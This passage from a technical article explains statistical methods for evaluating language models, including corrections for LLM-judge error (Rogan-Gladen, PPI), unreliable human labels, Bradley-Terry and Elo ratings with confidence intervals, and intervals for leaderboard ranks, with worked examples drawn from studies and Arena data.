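Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan-Gladen for a different reason. Human labels are expensive, so developers often reuse labels they collected for an earlier system, which may have been better or worse than the new one. Suppose 75% of the old system's answers were good. At that rate, our judge's two kinds of error cancel, so the average difference between human and judge labels is zero. Unweighted PPI would therefore leave the new system's score at 0.60, although the true rate is 0.50. Weighted PPI would do worse, estimating about 0.67, because it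 starts from the old system's 75%. Rogan-Gladen would still give 0.50. In Lee and colleagues' simulations, it was the only one of five methods that stayed unbiased when the share of good answers changed.

| Method | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen | The judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on the labelled answers as on the new ones |
| PPI | The average human-judge difference is the same in both sets, as it will be on average if the labelled answers are a random sample of those under evaluation |

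The first assumption failed badly in Fiedler's biology results. Fiedler also proves that PPI does not avoid the problem, because with labels from another system it is unbiased only if λ = 1/J, which turns it into Rogan-Gladen.

With labels for each model's own answers, weighted PPI did better than the other methods in Fiedler's study. On biology it correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated the lead at 14.2 points, with an interval from 9.0 to 19.5 that excludes the true lead of 4.8. This may have been bad luck, since all the estimates rest on one random split of the questions, and with such a poor judge the method relies almost entirely on the labelled questions.

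For a ranking, it is usually better to label a random sample of each system's own answers, using the same items for every system, and apply weighted PPI. Rogan-Gladen makes sense when only old labels are available and the judge's error rates are likely to hold for the new system. Checking whether they hold requires labels for the new system, which a developer could use in PPI instead. If the error rates depend on something measurable, such as answer length, Lee and colleagues suggest correcting short and long answers separately and averaging the results.

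A third approach accepts a little bias in exchange for lower variance. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, estimate the true rate and the judge's error rates together, but restrict the error rates to a plausible range that they calculate from the labels. This reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9%, or up to about 30% when they fitted the model separately to answers the judge was more and less confident about. The gains were largest when labels were scarce.

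### How many labels a judge can save

Adding a judge to a set of human labels is like having more labels. Dorner and colleagues prove that, for pass-or-fail scores, no unbiased method can multiply the effective number of labels by more than

1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the gold labels. In our example ρ² is 0.375, so the limit is 1.6. However many answers the judge grades, the 200 labels can never be worth more than 320.

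Their main result applies when the judge agrees with the gold labels at least half of the time, but no more often than the system's answers are good. In that case ρ² is at most 0.5, so the judge can at best halve the number of labels needed. For example, if 90% of a system's answers are good, a judge that passes every answer is useless but still agrees with the gold labels 90% of the time. A judge of that system with 90% agreement or less therefore does no better by this measure than a useless one.

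In tests on MMLU and MT-Bench with pass-or-fail verdicts, the gain stayed below a factor of two except when strong models judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. The limit does not apply if grading is much easier than the task. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts increased the gain, but it stayed below a factor of two for the strongest systems.

Those experiments used models from 2024 and earlier. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) had eight newer models grade one another's answers, with the answer key in place of human labels. It compared the Rogan-Gladen correction with using the labels directly, assuming unlimited judge calls. The correction needed fewer labels for only 6 of the 56 pairs of judge and system on MMLU-Pro, and for none on MMMU-Pro, which includes images. The correction helped most when GPT-5.5 judged Llama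 3.1 8B, where using the labels directly took 1.45 times as many labels.

Claude Sonnet 5 agreed with the answer key on 84% of GPT-5.5's answers, but correcting its verdicts with the Rogan-Gladen method took about four times as many labels as direct labelling. GPT-5.5 was right on 81% of the questions, so marking every answer correct would have produced almost the same agreement. A judge could contribute more through weighted PPI, which with enough labels should never do worse than the labels alone.

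Lee and colleagues' theory explains why so few judges qualify. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed 85% for Rogan-Gladen to beat direct labelling when a system's true rate is 50%, and 93% when the true rate is 90%. In a 2026 conference poster by Lee and colleagues, none of the judges they tested on Chatbot Arena is accurate enough.

Judge calls also cost money. Choi and colleagues calculated the price per human label at which the saved labels would pay for the judge calls. Across the six pairs where the correction saved labels, this break-even price ranged from $0.09 to $21.55.

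Choosing which answers to label can reduce the number of labels needed as much as using a judge does. Choi and colleagues grouped GPT-5.5's answers by the model's stated confidence, drew a random sample from each group in proportion to its size, and combined the results. With 200 labels, the typical error was 2.46 points, compared with about 2.8 points for a simple random sample. Grouping therefore reduced the error about as much as adding roughly a quarter more labels would. It works even if the model is overconfident, as long as its confidence is related to its accuracy. Taking equal numbers from every group gave a much larger error, 4.56 points, because most answers belonged to a few large groups.

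### When the human labels are unreliable

All of these corrections treat the human label as the truth. Suppose the labellers reject 10% of good answers and accept 10% of bad ones. If 80% of a system's answers are good, the labellers will accept 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of its answers, and the judge's estimate, once corrected with their labels, will also be 74%.

Such mistakes also undermine the main advantage of Rogan-Gladen, which is that error rates measured on one system can be used for another. If the labellers' errors are independent of the judge's, our judge, whose true specificity is 0.7, will appear to have a specificity of 0.64 when half of the answers are good and 0.52 when 80% are. The apparent error rates therefore depend on how good the system is.

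Choi and colleagues propose correcting the human labels first. Experts determine the right answers for a subset, which gives the labellers' sensitivity and specificity. If both are 90%, the Rogan-Gladen formula corrects the observed 74% to (0.74 + 0.9 − 1) / 0.8 = 80%. Using the same labels to recover the judge's true error rates requires the judge and the labellers to err independently. If both accept the same persuasive but wrong answers, the judge will look more accurate than it is.

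Human labels are much more reliable on some tasks than on others. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people rated 300 responses, and the average correlation between pairs of raters was 0.967. In *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026), which tests whether models give in to pressure to change their answers, two people had a kappa of only 0.395, while the judge's kappa with people on the same items was 0.405 to 0.469. With 30 items, those figures are too imprecise to rank the judge against the people, but they suggest that the labels were ambiguous. Experts also disagree. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) describe two experiments at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in which a second committee rejected about half of the papers that the first had accepted.

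*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) lists untrained workers, unclear guidelines and subjective tasks as possible causes of low agreement. It also warns that researchers could make a judge look good by comparing it with weak labellers. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) adds another cause, which is that an item can have more than one correct rating, depending on how a person reads the instructions.

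How to handle disagreement between human labelers depends on what the score is supposed to measure. If it measures whether a calculation is correct, disagreement means that someone is wrong, and expert review of disputed items will improve the labels. If it measures which answer people prefer, disagreement is part of the result, because the target is the share of people who would prefer each answer. One vote per item from a randomly chosen person gives an unbiased estimate of that share. Using the majority vote instead would exaggerate slight preferences, as it does with repeated runs of a judge.

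A preference score also depends on which people the developer asks. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, studied MultiPref, a dataset in which two crowdworkers and two experts compared each pair of answers. The two experts disagreed with each other on 50.1% of the answer pairs. On the 2,885 answer pairs where the experts agreed with each other and the crowdworkers agreed with each other, the two groups picked opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Jha did not compare one pair of experts with another, so some of that 9.2% may be disagreement that any two pairs of people would show.

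The crowdworkers' and experts' votes ranked the six models in the same order, but Jha estimates a 28% chance of at least one model changing place. With ten models spread over the same range of win rates, the chance would be 86%. The three judges in the study agreed with the crowdworkers more often than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 points. A judge's measured accuracy therefore depends partly on who supplied the labels, and Jha recommends reporting which group supplied them and keeping each person's labels instead of only the majority label.

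## Confidence intervals for ratings from pairwise comparisons

Unlike a pass rate, a pairwise verdict depends on two systems. If X beats Y in 55% of comparisons, X may be strong or Y may be weak, and telling which requires comparisons with other systems. A leaderboard built on pairwise verdicts therefore estimates all its ratings together, and an error in one rating affects the others.

### The Bradley-Terry model and the Elo scale

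The usual method is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each system i a strength θᵢ, and the probability that i beats j depends only on the difference between their strengths:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θᵢ − θⱼ)))

The fitted strengths are the ones that make the observed verdicts most likely. They maximise

log-likelihood = sum over comparisons of [y log P + (1 − y) log(1 − P)]

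where y is 1 if the first system won and 0 if it lost. With only two systems, the maximum is where P equals the observed win rate. With more, the strengths are a compromise between all the results.

Under this model, the odds that A beats C equal the odds that A beats B multiplied by the odds that B beats C. If A beats B 60% of the time (odds of 1.5) and B beats C 60% of the time, A should beat C 69% of the time (odds of 2.25). A leaderboard can therefore rank A against C even if the judge has never compared them, as long as the judge's preferences follow this rule.

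Leaderboards usually convert the strengths to the Elo scale from chess:

rating = constant + (400 / ln 10) × θ = constant + 173.7 × θ

| Elo lead | Expected win rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 51.4% |
| 35 | 55% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

A chess player's Elo rating changes after every game, so it depends on the order of the games. *Chatbot Arena* first reported ratings of this kind, then switched to fitting all the votes at once because that gives better estimates. Many leaderboards still call the result an Elo rating.

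Suppose X wins 220 of 400 comparisons with Y, or 55%. The difference in strength is ln(0.55 / 0.45) = 0.201, which is 35 Elo points. Its standard error is 1 / √(n × p(1 − p)) = 1 / √(400 × 0.2475) = 0.1005, or 17.5 points. The 95% interval is 35 plus or minus 34 points, so X's lead is only just distinguishable from zero.

For two closely matched systems, the margin of error after n direct comparisons is about 681 / √n points. Detecting a 10-point lead with 80% probability takes about 9,500 direct comparisons. Comparisons with other systems also reduce the margin of error because they provide information about the two systems' strengths.

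### Ties and one-sided results

The likelihood above has no category for ties. The simplest fix is to set y to one half, which counts a tie as half a win and half a loss. Another is to drop ties. Suppose X wins 160 comparisons, loses 120 and ties 120. If ties count as half a win, X scores 220 out of 400 and leads by 35 rating points. If ties are dropped, X wins 160 of 280 and leads by 50.

The choice between dropping unresolved pairs and counting them as ties can matter even more in practice. In *What Proves You Wrong*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Pro compare research proposals from four models, judging each pair in both orders. In 250 of the 1,200 pairs, neither proposal won both times. According to the paper, the ratings use only the other 950 pairs. But the published strengths, which put GPT-5.2 about 90 Elo points above Claude Sonnet 4.6, match a fit that counts the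 250 unresolved pairs as ties. Leaving those pairs out increases the lead to about 157 points.

Other models give ties their own probability. In the Rao-Kupper model, the judge declares a tie when the difference between the two answers is below a threshold, so closely matched systems tie more often. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) found that a single threshold for all pairs fitted Chatbot Arena's ties poorly, with errors of more than 10%. Letting the threshold vary between pairs reduced the error about a hundredfold.

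A system that wins every comparison has no finite rating, because raising its strength always makes the results more likely. Statisticians call this complete separation. Even if a system loses 2 of its 100 comparisons, about 13% of bootstrap resamples will contain neither loss, and its rating will be infinite in each of them. A small penalty on extreme strengths keeps the ratings finite, but the ratings then depend partly on the size of the penalty. Wang and colleagues decided in advance to rely only on the order of the systems in such cases.

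### Three kinds of interval

The interval in the first example is model-based. It assumes that the Bradley-Terry model is correct and that every comparison is an independent win or loss. For two systems, the variance of the difference in strength is then 1 / (n × p(1 − p)).

The sandwich interval replaces part of this assumption with the observed scatter of the results. For two systems, its variance is

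sum of (y − p)² / (n × p(1 − p))²

If there are only wins and losses, the two formulas agree. With the 120 ties from the earlier example, the sum of squares is 69 instead of 99, because a tie is never far from the expected result. The sandwich margin is 29 points, while the model-based margin is still 34.

Model-based intervals can also be too narrow. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Chatbot Arena handles ties by counting each win or loss as two matches with the same result, and each tie as one win and one loss. This gives the right ratings, but software that treated the 800 resulting matches as independent would report a margin of only 24 points.

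If the Bradley-Terry model is wrong, the sandwich interval remains valid in large samples, but it is then an interval for the strength that would fit best if the same mix of comparisons continued indefinitely. If a system does unusually well against weak opponents and badly against strong ones, for example, no single strength describes it, and its fitted strength depends on which opponents it met. *Chatbot Arena* makes the mix explicit by weighting the votes as if every pair of models had met equally often.

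The bootstrap repeatedly resamples the comparisons, refits all the ratings each time, and takes the middle 95% of each system's ratings as its confidence interval. In large samples, this interval is usually close to the one from the sandwich estimator.

| Interval | What it requires | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Model-based | A correct model and independent wins and losses | Wrong width with ties, weights or a poor fit |
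| Sandwich | Many independent comparisons, or many independent groups | Unreliable in small samples |
| Bootstrap | The same as the sandwich | Slow, and breaks down when results are one-sided |

### Arena's method and the boards that copied it

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks models by human votes. Visitors enter a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for one. Judge-based leaderboards adopted Arena's statistical methods.

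In 2024, *Chatbot Arena* compared bootstrap and sandwich confidence intervals using 213,576 past votes and simulations. The two kinds of interval often looked the same. The sandwich intervals were wider but more stable in small samples, and slightly narrower in large ones. In simulations with known ratings, their coverage was about right regardless of the number of models. The paper chose the sandwich intervals for these reasons.

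The live leaderboard switched later. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), it used the bootstrap until July 2025, then moved to a closed-form interval based on the central limit theorem for M-estimators, the general theory behind the sandwich estimator. Arena compared the new intervals with bootstrap ones and found them very close.

The main reason for the switch was computing time. *Reliable, Reproducible, and Really Fast Leaderboards with Evalica* (Ustalov, 2024) reports that an older Bradley-Terry program took 52 seconds to process 1.7 million Chatbot Arena votes. At that speed, a bootstrap with 1,000 resamples would take over 14 hours. Ustalov's program took 1.2 seconds, which would cut the bootstrap to about 20 minutes. LMArena, as the company was then called, later published its own code and reported a speedup of more than 30 times, partly from dropping the bootstrap.

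At the same time, Arena began to give more weight to pairs of models with few votes. This made the intervals wider, because a small number of votes now had a large influence. (Arena also publishes a rank spread for each model, which the next section covers.)

In May 2026, Arena started counting votes from battles that it inserts into ordinary chats. Voters in these battles favoured the answer on the left, and also favoured models from the same company as the model they had been chatting with. Arena added a term for each bias to the model. With a term for position, for example, the log-odds that i beats j become

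θᵢ − θⱼ + γ × (1 if i is on the left, −1 if i is on the right)

A judge-based leaderboard could handle order effects in the same way if it randomises the order. But the term removes only the average bias, so a judge that favours the first answer more for some systems than for others would still distort the ratings.

Arena-Hard is the best-known judge-based leaderboard to borrow the method. In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) selected 500 difficult prompts from 200,000 written by Chatbot Arena users. A judge such as GPT-4-Turbo compares each system's answer with the answer from a fixed baseline, GPT-4-0314, in both orders, which gives 1,000 verdicts per system. Li and colleagues fit a Bradley-Terry model to these comparisons and bootstrap them. With a single baseline, the Bradley-Terry model adds little, because each system's rating is the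 log-odds of its win rate against the baseline.

Li and colleagues also proposed separability, the share of pairs of systems whose intervals do not overlap. It was 87.4% for Arena-Hard and 22.6% for MT-Bench. Separability is useful for comparing benchmarks only if the intervals are right, because leaving out some of a benchmark's noise would narrow its intervals and raise its separability.

### How the reference system affects the other intervals

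Adding 100 points to every rating changes no predicted win rate, so the data determine only the differences between ratings. To assign specific numbers, a leaderboard needs a fixed reference point. In the Chatbot Arena data that Huang and colleagues analysed, the model Mixtral 8x7B always has a rating of 1,114. Ameli and colleagues instead set the average strength to zero.

This choice affects the intervals but not the ranking. Suppose A, B and C are equally strong and each pair has been compared 400 times.

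| | A | B | C | Lead of B over C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed | ±0 | ±28 | ±28 | ±28 |
| Average fixed | ±16 | ±16 | ±16 | ±28 |

Fixing A's rating makes it look certain and moves the uncertainty about A into the intervals for B and C. Treating those two intervals as independent gives a margin of √(28² + 28²), or about 40 points, for B's lead over C, which is too wide. With the average fixed, the same calculation gives 23 points, which is too narrow. This second error shrinks as the number of systems grows, and with 20 equally matched systems the margin is only about 3% too narrow.

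A reference model with few comparisons widens the other models' intervals even more. Suppose B and C have met 10,000 times, but A has only 100 comparisons in total. With A's rating fixed, B and C each have a margin of about 68 points, although the margin on B's lead over C is only 7. A leaderboard should therefore use a reference with many comparisons, or fix the average rating instead, and should publish intervals for the differences that matter. A bootstrap gives these intervals directly if it records the difference in each resample.

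A fixed baseline such as Arena-Hard's is also inefficient for comparing the other systems with one another. For closely matched systems and the same total number of independent verdicts, the variance of the estimated difference between two non-baseline systems is twice as large as when every system is compared with every other. The variance is even larger if the baseline is much weaker or stronger than the other systems, because at a 90% win rate it takes 2.8 times as many verdicts to estimate a difference in strength as precisely as at 50%.

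### Comparisons that share a prompt

If four systems answer the same prompt, the judge can make six comparisons. These comparisons are not independent, because a system that misunderstands the prompt will probably lose all three of its own. Judging each pair in both orders adds verdicts but little new information about the systems. If X's 55% win rate came from 200 prompts judged in both orders, and the two verdicts always agreed, the margin would be 48 Elo points instead of 34.

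Wang and colleagues therefore count the two orders as one observation. Their 1,200 pairs came from 200 sets of scientific papers, and each of the four models wrote one proposal per set. When they resampled whole sets of papers instead of single pairs, the intervals became 11% to 27% wider, a loss of precision equivalent to discarding 19% to 38% of the comparisons. Both methods gave the same ranking in all 10,000 resamples, because the gaps between the four models were large. On a leaderboard with smaller gaps, intervals 27% wider could easily make a clear lead uncertain.

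The sandwich formula can make the same correction by summing the deviations y − p within each prompt and then squaring the sums, which has the same effect as the clustered standard error described earlier.

Human votes also come in groups. The 243,329 votes in *Chatbot Arena* came from 90,051 people, and someone who likes long answers may vote for them every time. The paper's formula adds up the votes individually, so it doesn't account for this. Arena does limit the influence of its most common prompts by keeping only some of the votes on them, which removes around 10% of all votes.

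### Removing a few comparisons

Huang and colleagues asked how few comparisons someone would have to remove from a leaderboard to change its leader. Trying every combination is impossible, so they estimate how much each comparison contributes to the gap between two systems, remove the ones that contribute most, and refit the ratings. The refit confirms every change they report, but the method may miss smaller sets that would also change the leader.

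| Data | Who judged | Comparisons removed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena | Language model | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| MT-Bench | Language model | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
| MT-Bench | People | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |
| Professional tennis | Match results | 6 of 278 | 2.2% |

In the first row, the two votes were GPT-4-1106-preview's losses to the models in 43rd and 45th place. Removing these votes moved it from second place to first. Upsets have the most influence because the result is so far from what the rating model predicts. Huang and colleagues found no consistent difference between human and automated judging.

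These percentages are easy to misread, because the share of data that must be removed to reverse a lead depends on the size of the dataset. When two systems are compared n times, removing about 2√n of the leader's wins erases a lead that is just statistically significant. That is about 10% of the data with 400 comparisons but under 1% with 50,000. Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench is more robust because of its expert voters and carefully written questions. Its smaller size probably explains part of the difference, since the tennis data also look robust by this measure even though removing six matches is enough to reverse the lead.

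A lead that depends on two votes out of 57,477 is far too small to be statistically significant, so an interval for the difference would also show that the lead is uncertain. However, Huang and colleagues found leaderboards where bootstrap intervals showed a single clear leader, but that model lost its sole lead when a small share of votes was removed. The test is most useful for finding the comparisons that a lead depends on, so that someone can read them and check whether the verdicts make sense.

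### Preferences that run in circles

A judge may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, a cycle that the Bradley-Terry model cannot represent. If each of these preferences holds in 60% of comparisons, the model gives all three systems the same rating and predicts a 50% win rate for every pair. More data narrows the intervals around these equal ratings but does not improve the predictions.

With a fixed baseline, the ranking would depend entirely on which system is the baseline:

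| Baseline | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | C | A | B |
| B | A | B | C |
| C | B | C | A |

*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) measured how often a judge's preferences run in a circle (A over B, B over C, but C over A). It tested two older judges on groups of three models, using prompts from AlpacaEval, a benchmark that compares each system with a fixed baseline. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were circular on 4.0% of prompts when the models differed clearly in quality and on 8.5% when all three were similar. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the figure was between 21% and 23% in every group, not much better than the 25% expected from a judge that decided each comparison by tossing a coin.

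Most of the circles, in which model A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, cancelled out over many prompts. Xu and colleagues found none among the average win rates of 20 models when GPT-4-Turbo judged each pair in both orders. But the size of a model's lead still depended on its opponent, and the ranking changed when they used Llama 3 70B instead of Claude 3 Opus as the baseline.

Their remedy is to compare every system with every other and then fit a Bradley-Terry model. This modestly raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, from 95.0% to 96.4%, but adding a system to a leaderboard of 20 takes 20 sets of comparisons instead of one. A version with fewer comparisons first places the new system roughly, then compares it with opponents near its level. This takes about five sets for a leaderboard of 20 and gave nearly the same results.

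*Chatbot Arena* instead proposes a score that doesn't assume a single strength explains all the results. To score a system, it adds up the log-odds along each chain of comparisons leading to that system, then averages over all the chains. If the Bradley-Terry model is correct, this gives the same strengths as that model. If preferences are circular, the score is still well defined and its confidence interval is still valid in large samples. But any single ranking must order the three systems or declare them tied, so it hides the circle.

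### Changing the judge

All the intervals so far describe the rating that one judge would give with more comparisons of the same kind. They don't include the variation between judges. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (Kargi and Salinas, 2026) gives an example from the Arena-Hard leaderboard in May 2026, where Gemini 2.5 had a win rate of 79.0%, plus or minus 2 points, with one judge and 49.1%, plus or minus 2.5, with another. With the change of judge, it fell from second place to eighth, and its Elo lead over the baseline went from about 230 points to −6.

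Each interval may be correct for its own judge. The variance components described earlier can account for differences between judges, but a developer needs human ratings for at least some systems to account for the difference between a judge and people.

### Intervals for the gap between judge and human ratings

Kargi and Salinas started with 55 models already rated by human votes on Arena. Eight open-weight judges each graded about 25,000 of the same matchups. Each judge scored both answers from 1 to 10 on six criteria, with the answers shown in both orders, and the average difference s shows which answer the judge preferred and by how much.

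Ratings computed from the judges' verdicts, with each verdict counted as a win, a loss or a tie, put the models in nearly the same order as the human ratings, with a rank correlation between 0.87 and 0.98. But the ratings were too spread out, so strong models were rated too high and weak ones too low. The average error was 45.9 Elo points.

Kargi and Salinas attribute this to lost information, since a win by 9 to 8 counts as much as a win by 8 to 2. Like majority voting, treating these wins equally exaggerates slight preferences.

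The solution is to turn the score gap into a probability and use it in place of y in the likelihood:

y = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × s))

With β = 0.5, a gap of 1 point counts as 62% of a win, and a gap of 4 points as 88%. Kargi and Salinas estimate β from human votes on the other models, so they need no votes on the model they are rating. The size of the gap is informative, because where both the judge and the person chose a winner, they agreed 53% of the time when the gap was small and 85% when it was more than 4 points.

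With these probabilities, the average error fell from 45.9 to 17.9 Elo points, and it fell by at least 39% for every judge. The order of the models hardly changed because the judges had already ranked them well. The new method mainly corrected the distances between the models' ratings.

The remaining error is too large to ignore, so Kargi and Salinas add an interval based on how wrong the judge was about other models. The technique is called split conformal prediction, and works as follows:

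1. For each of n models with a human rating, take the absolute difference between its judge rating and its human rating, and divide it by the bootstrap standard error of the judge rating.
2. Sort the n results. For a 90% interval, take the one in position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up, and call it q.
3. For a new model, the interval is its judge rating plus or minus q times its own standard error.

With 27 models, q is the 26th smallest result. If q is 4 and the new model has a standard error of 10 points, the interval is the judge rating plus or minus 40 points, compared with plus or minus 16 for an ordinary 90% interval. The wider interval includes the judge's typical errors in rating whole models, which resampling its verdicts cannot detect.

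Kargi and Salinas tested this on five random splits of the 55 models, using 27 to set q and 28 to check the intervals. The intervals contained the human rating 92% to 96% of the time, depending on the judge. Their typical width was 74 to 143 points, compared with 132 to 261 points when each verdict was only a win, loss or tie. Even a 74-point interval extends about 37 points either side of the estimate, so the method can place a new model in the right part of the leaderboard but often cannot separate it from its neighbours.

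Unlike the corrections in the previous section, this method needs no human labels for the new system. It assumes instead that the new model is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that the judge's error about it could just as well have been the error about one of them. A new model that is much stronger than the other 55, or that writes in a style the judge has never encountered, may break this assumption. A different set of prompts may also break it, and Kargi and Salinas report some failures with Qwen judges when they moved to other collections of votes.

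The 90% coverage is also an average over all models. The intervals could cover nearly every other model and still usually miss those from the judge's own family, whose answers the judge may favour. Kargi and Salinas advise rechecking the score gaps and recalculating q with suitable models before using the intervals in a new setting. For a frontier model, there may be few suitable models.

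## Confidence intervals for ranks

A system's true rank is one plus the number of systems that are truly better. It therefore depends on every score on the leaderboard, and it changes in whole steps. If two systems are 0.1 points apart, an error of 0.2 points barely changes either score but can swap their ranks.

Suppose a leaderboard has four systems with the following ratings and independent errors.

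| System | Rating | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1500 ± 6 | 1494 to 1506 |
| B | 1492 ± 5 | 1487 to 1497 |
| C | 1488 ± 9 | 1479 to 1497 |
| D | 1470 ± 6 | 1464 to 1476 |

A has the highest rating, but its interval overlaps B's and C's. Uncertainty about one system also makes the other systems' ranks uncertain. If C's margin were 1 point instead of 9, its interval would end at 1489, below the start of A's. A could then rank no lower than second, even though its own interval had not changed.

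### Arena's rank spread

Arena publishes two ranks for each model. The raw rank is the model's position in the order of scores, with no ties. The rank spread runs from the best to the worst place that the score intervals allow:

best place = 1 + number of systems whose lower end is above this system's upper end

worst place = 1 + number of other systems whose upper end is above this system's lower end

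A system would get its best rank if its true score were at the top of its confidence interval and every other system's were at the bottom, and its worst rank in the opposite case.

B could be first because no other system's interval starts above 1497, where B's ends. B could also be third because the intervals of A and C both end above 1487, where B's starts. A and C have the same range of possible ranks, 1 to 3. D is fourth because its interval ends at 1476, below the start of the other three.

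Arena also says that two models are tied if their rank spreads overlap, but this doesn't follow from the formulas. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) lists the score intervals for 45 models from an Arena dataset. The intervals for OpenAI's o3 (1,076 to 1,089) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (1,058 to 1,070) don't overlap, so o3 was ahead even by Arena's own rule. Yet their rank spreads, 2 to 7 and 4 to 8, do overlap, because the score intervals of four other models overlap with both. The interval for the difference between two models' scores is a better way to compare them.

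### What the spread guarantees

If every score interval contains its system's true score, every rank spread is correct. But the 95% confidence level applies to each interval separately. On a leaderboard with 45 independent intervals, all of them contain their true scores only about 10% of the time.

That figure makes the rule look worse than it is, because a score can fall outside its interval without affecting any rank spread. The rule also requires a large gap, since two equally precise intervals stop overlapping only when the gap reaches 2.77 standard errors of the difference. If the systems are equal, a gap that large occurs by chance about 0.6% of the time.

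The rule is more likely to go wrong when more systems are nearly tied. The table shows how often it goes wrong if all the systems are exactly equal, with equally wide intervals and independent errors. Any system could then hold any rank, so a correct spread has to include every rank.

| Equal systems | Chance that a given system's spread is too narrow | Chance that at least one spread is too narrow |
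|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2% | 3% |
| 10 | 4% | 15% |
| 45 | 12% | 77% |

The spread is therefore wider than necessary on a short leaderboard and can be too narrow on a long one with many similar systems. It also depends on which system the leaderboard uses as its reference, because that choice changes the separate intervals.

### Testing the differences

A more direct method is to test the difference between each pair of systems and count the clear wins and losses. A leads B by 8 points. The standard error of this lead is √(6² + 5²) / 1.96 = 3.98, so the lead is z = 2.01 standard errors. A leads C by 12 points, or z = 2.17. Both z values exceed 1.96, so separate tests at the 5% level would put A alone in first place.

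But A's rank rests on three tests, and each has its own chance of a false alarm. Holm's correction keeps the chance of any false alarm below a chosen limit. Neuhof and Benjamini apply it once to the systems that a given system might beat and once to those that might beat it, with a limit of 2.5% each time. For the systems that A might beat, it works as follows:

1. Sort the one-sided p-values: below 0.001 for D, 0.015 for C and 0.022 for B.
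2. Compare the smallest with 0.025 / 3 = 0.0083. A clearly beats D.
3. Compare the next with 0.025 / 2 = 0.0125. C's p-value is larger, so the procedure stops, and A's leads over both C and B remain uncertain.

A's worst place is the number of systems minus the number it clearly beats, which is 4 − 1 = 3. Its best place is one plus the number of systems that clearly beat it, which is 1 + 0 = 1. Repeating this for the other systems gives the same intervals as Arena's rule.

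| System | Rank spread | Separate tests | Tests with Holm's correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 to 3 | 1 | 1 to 3 |
| B | 1 to 3 | 2 to 3 | 1 to 3 |
| C | 1 to 3 | 2 to 3 | 1 to 3 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The two methods do not always agree. When the systems' scores are equally precise, Arena's rule requires a gap of 2.77 standard errors regardless of the number of systems, whereas Holm's first comparison requires 2.39 with four systems, 2.77 with ten and 3.25 with 45. On the 45 models from Arena, Holm's intervals were identical to the rank spread for 23 models, wider for 21 and narrower for one. Claude Sonnet 4 had the largest change, from 27–32 to 25–35. Arena's simpler rule was therefore a reasonable approximation to Holm's method on that leaderboard.

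Holm's method needs only a p-value for each pair of systems, so it works for average scores as well as for ratings. If they all answered the same items, the p-values should come from paired differences.

### One system or all of them

Holm's intervals, as used here, are valid for one system at a time. On a leaderboard with 45 such intervals, two or three could be wrong. They suit a developer who chose their own system before seeing the results and wants to know where it ranks. A reader who looks up the top-ranked system has chosen it because of its score, and Neuhof and Benjamini warn that their guarantee does not cover selection after ranking. That reader needs intervals that are valid for all the systems at once.

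Mogstad, Romano and colleagues (2020), in *Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighborhoods*, give a general method:

1. Estimate the difference between every pair of systems and its standard error.
2. Find a multiplier, larger than 1.96, that makes the intervals for all these differences hold together 95% of the time. A bootstrap can supply it by recording the largest standardised error among all the pairs in each resample.
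3. For each system, count how many others are clearly ahead and how many are clearly behind, and convert the counts into a best and a worst place as before.

For the four systems in the example, the multiplier is about 2.57. D's smallest deficit is to C, at z = 3.26, so D stays fourth and the intervals do not change. With 45 systems, a simple correction for testing all 990 pairs raises the multiplier to about 4. An interval for a single system can use a smaller multiplier because it involves only that system's 44 differences.

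Another way to cover all the systems is to widen the score intervals until they are all correct at once with the stated confidence, and then apply a rule like Arena's. In the example, each margin would have to grow by 27%. C's interval would then start at 1476.6, below the end of D's at 1477.6, so C's rank interval would become 1 to 4 and D's 3 to 4. This extra uncertainty is unnecessary, since the test of the difference easily separates C from D. An earlier method by Klein and colleagues relies on such score intervals, and in simulations Mogstad and colleagues found that it generally gave much wider rank intervals than their own method.

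Their method can also be improved step by step. Once it establishes that some systems are ahead or behind, it drops those comparisons and recalculates a smaller multiplier for the rest, which may reveal further differences. This resembles Holm's procedure but also accounts for the correlation between the tests.

Readers often care only about the top of the table, so Mogstad and colleagues construct a set that contains all the true top k with 95% confidence. In their example of five US areas ranked by children's upward mobility, the set for the top one contains a single area, but the set for the top two contains four. Such sets can prevent expensive mistakes. An experiment in the Seattle area helped low-income families move to neighbourhoods whose estimated mobility was in the top third. Mogstad and colleagues found that these neighbourhoods did not have significantly higher mobility than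 the others, so the classification may have reflected only noise.

### Why the ordinary bootstrap fails near ties

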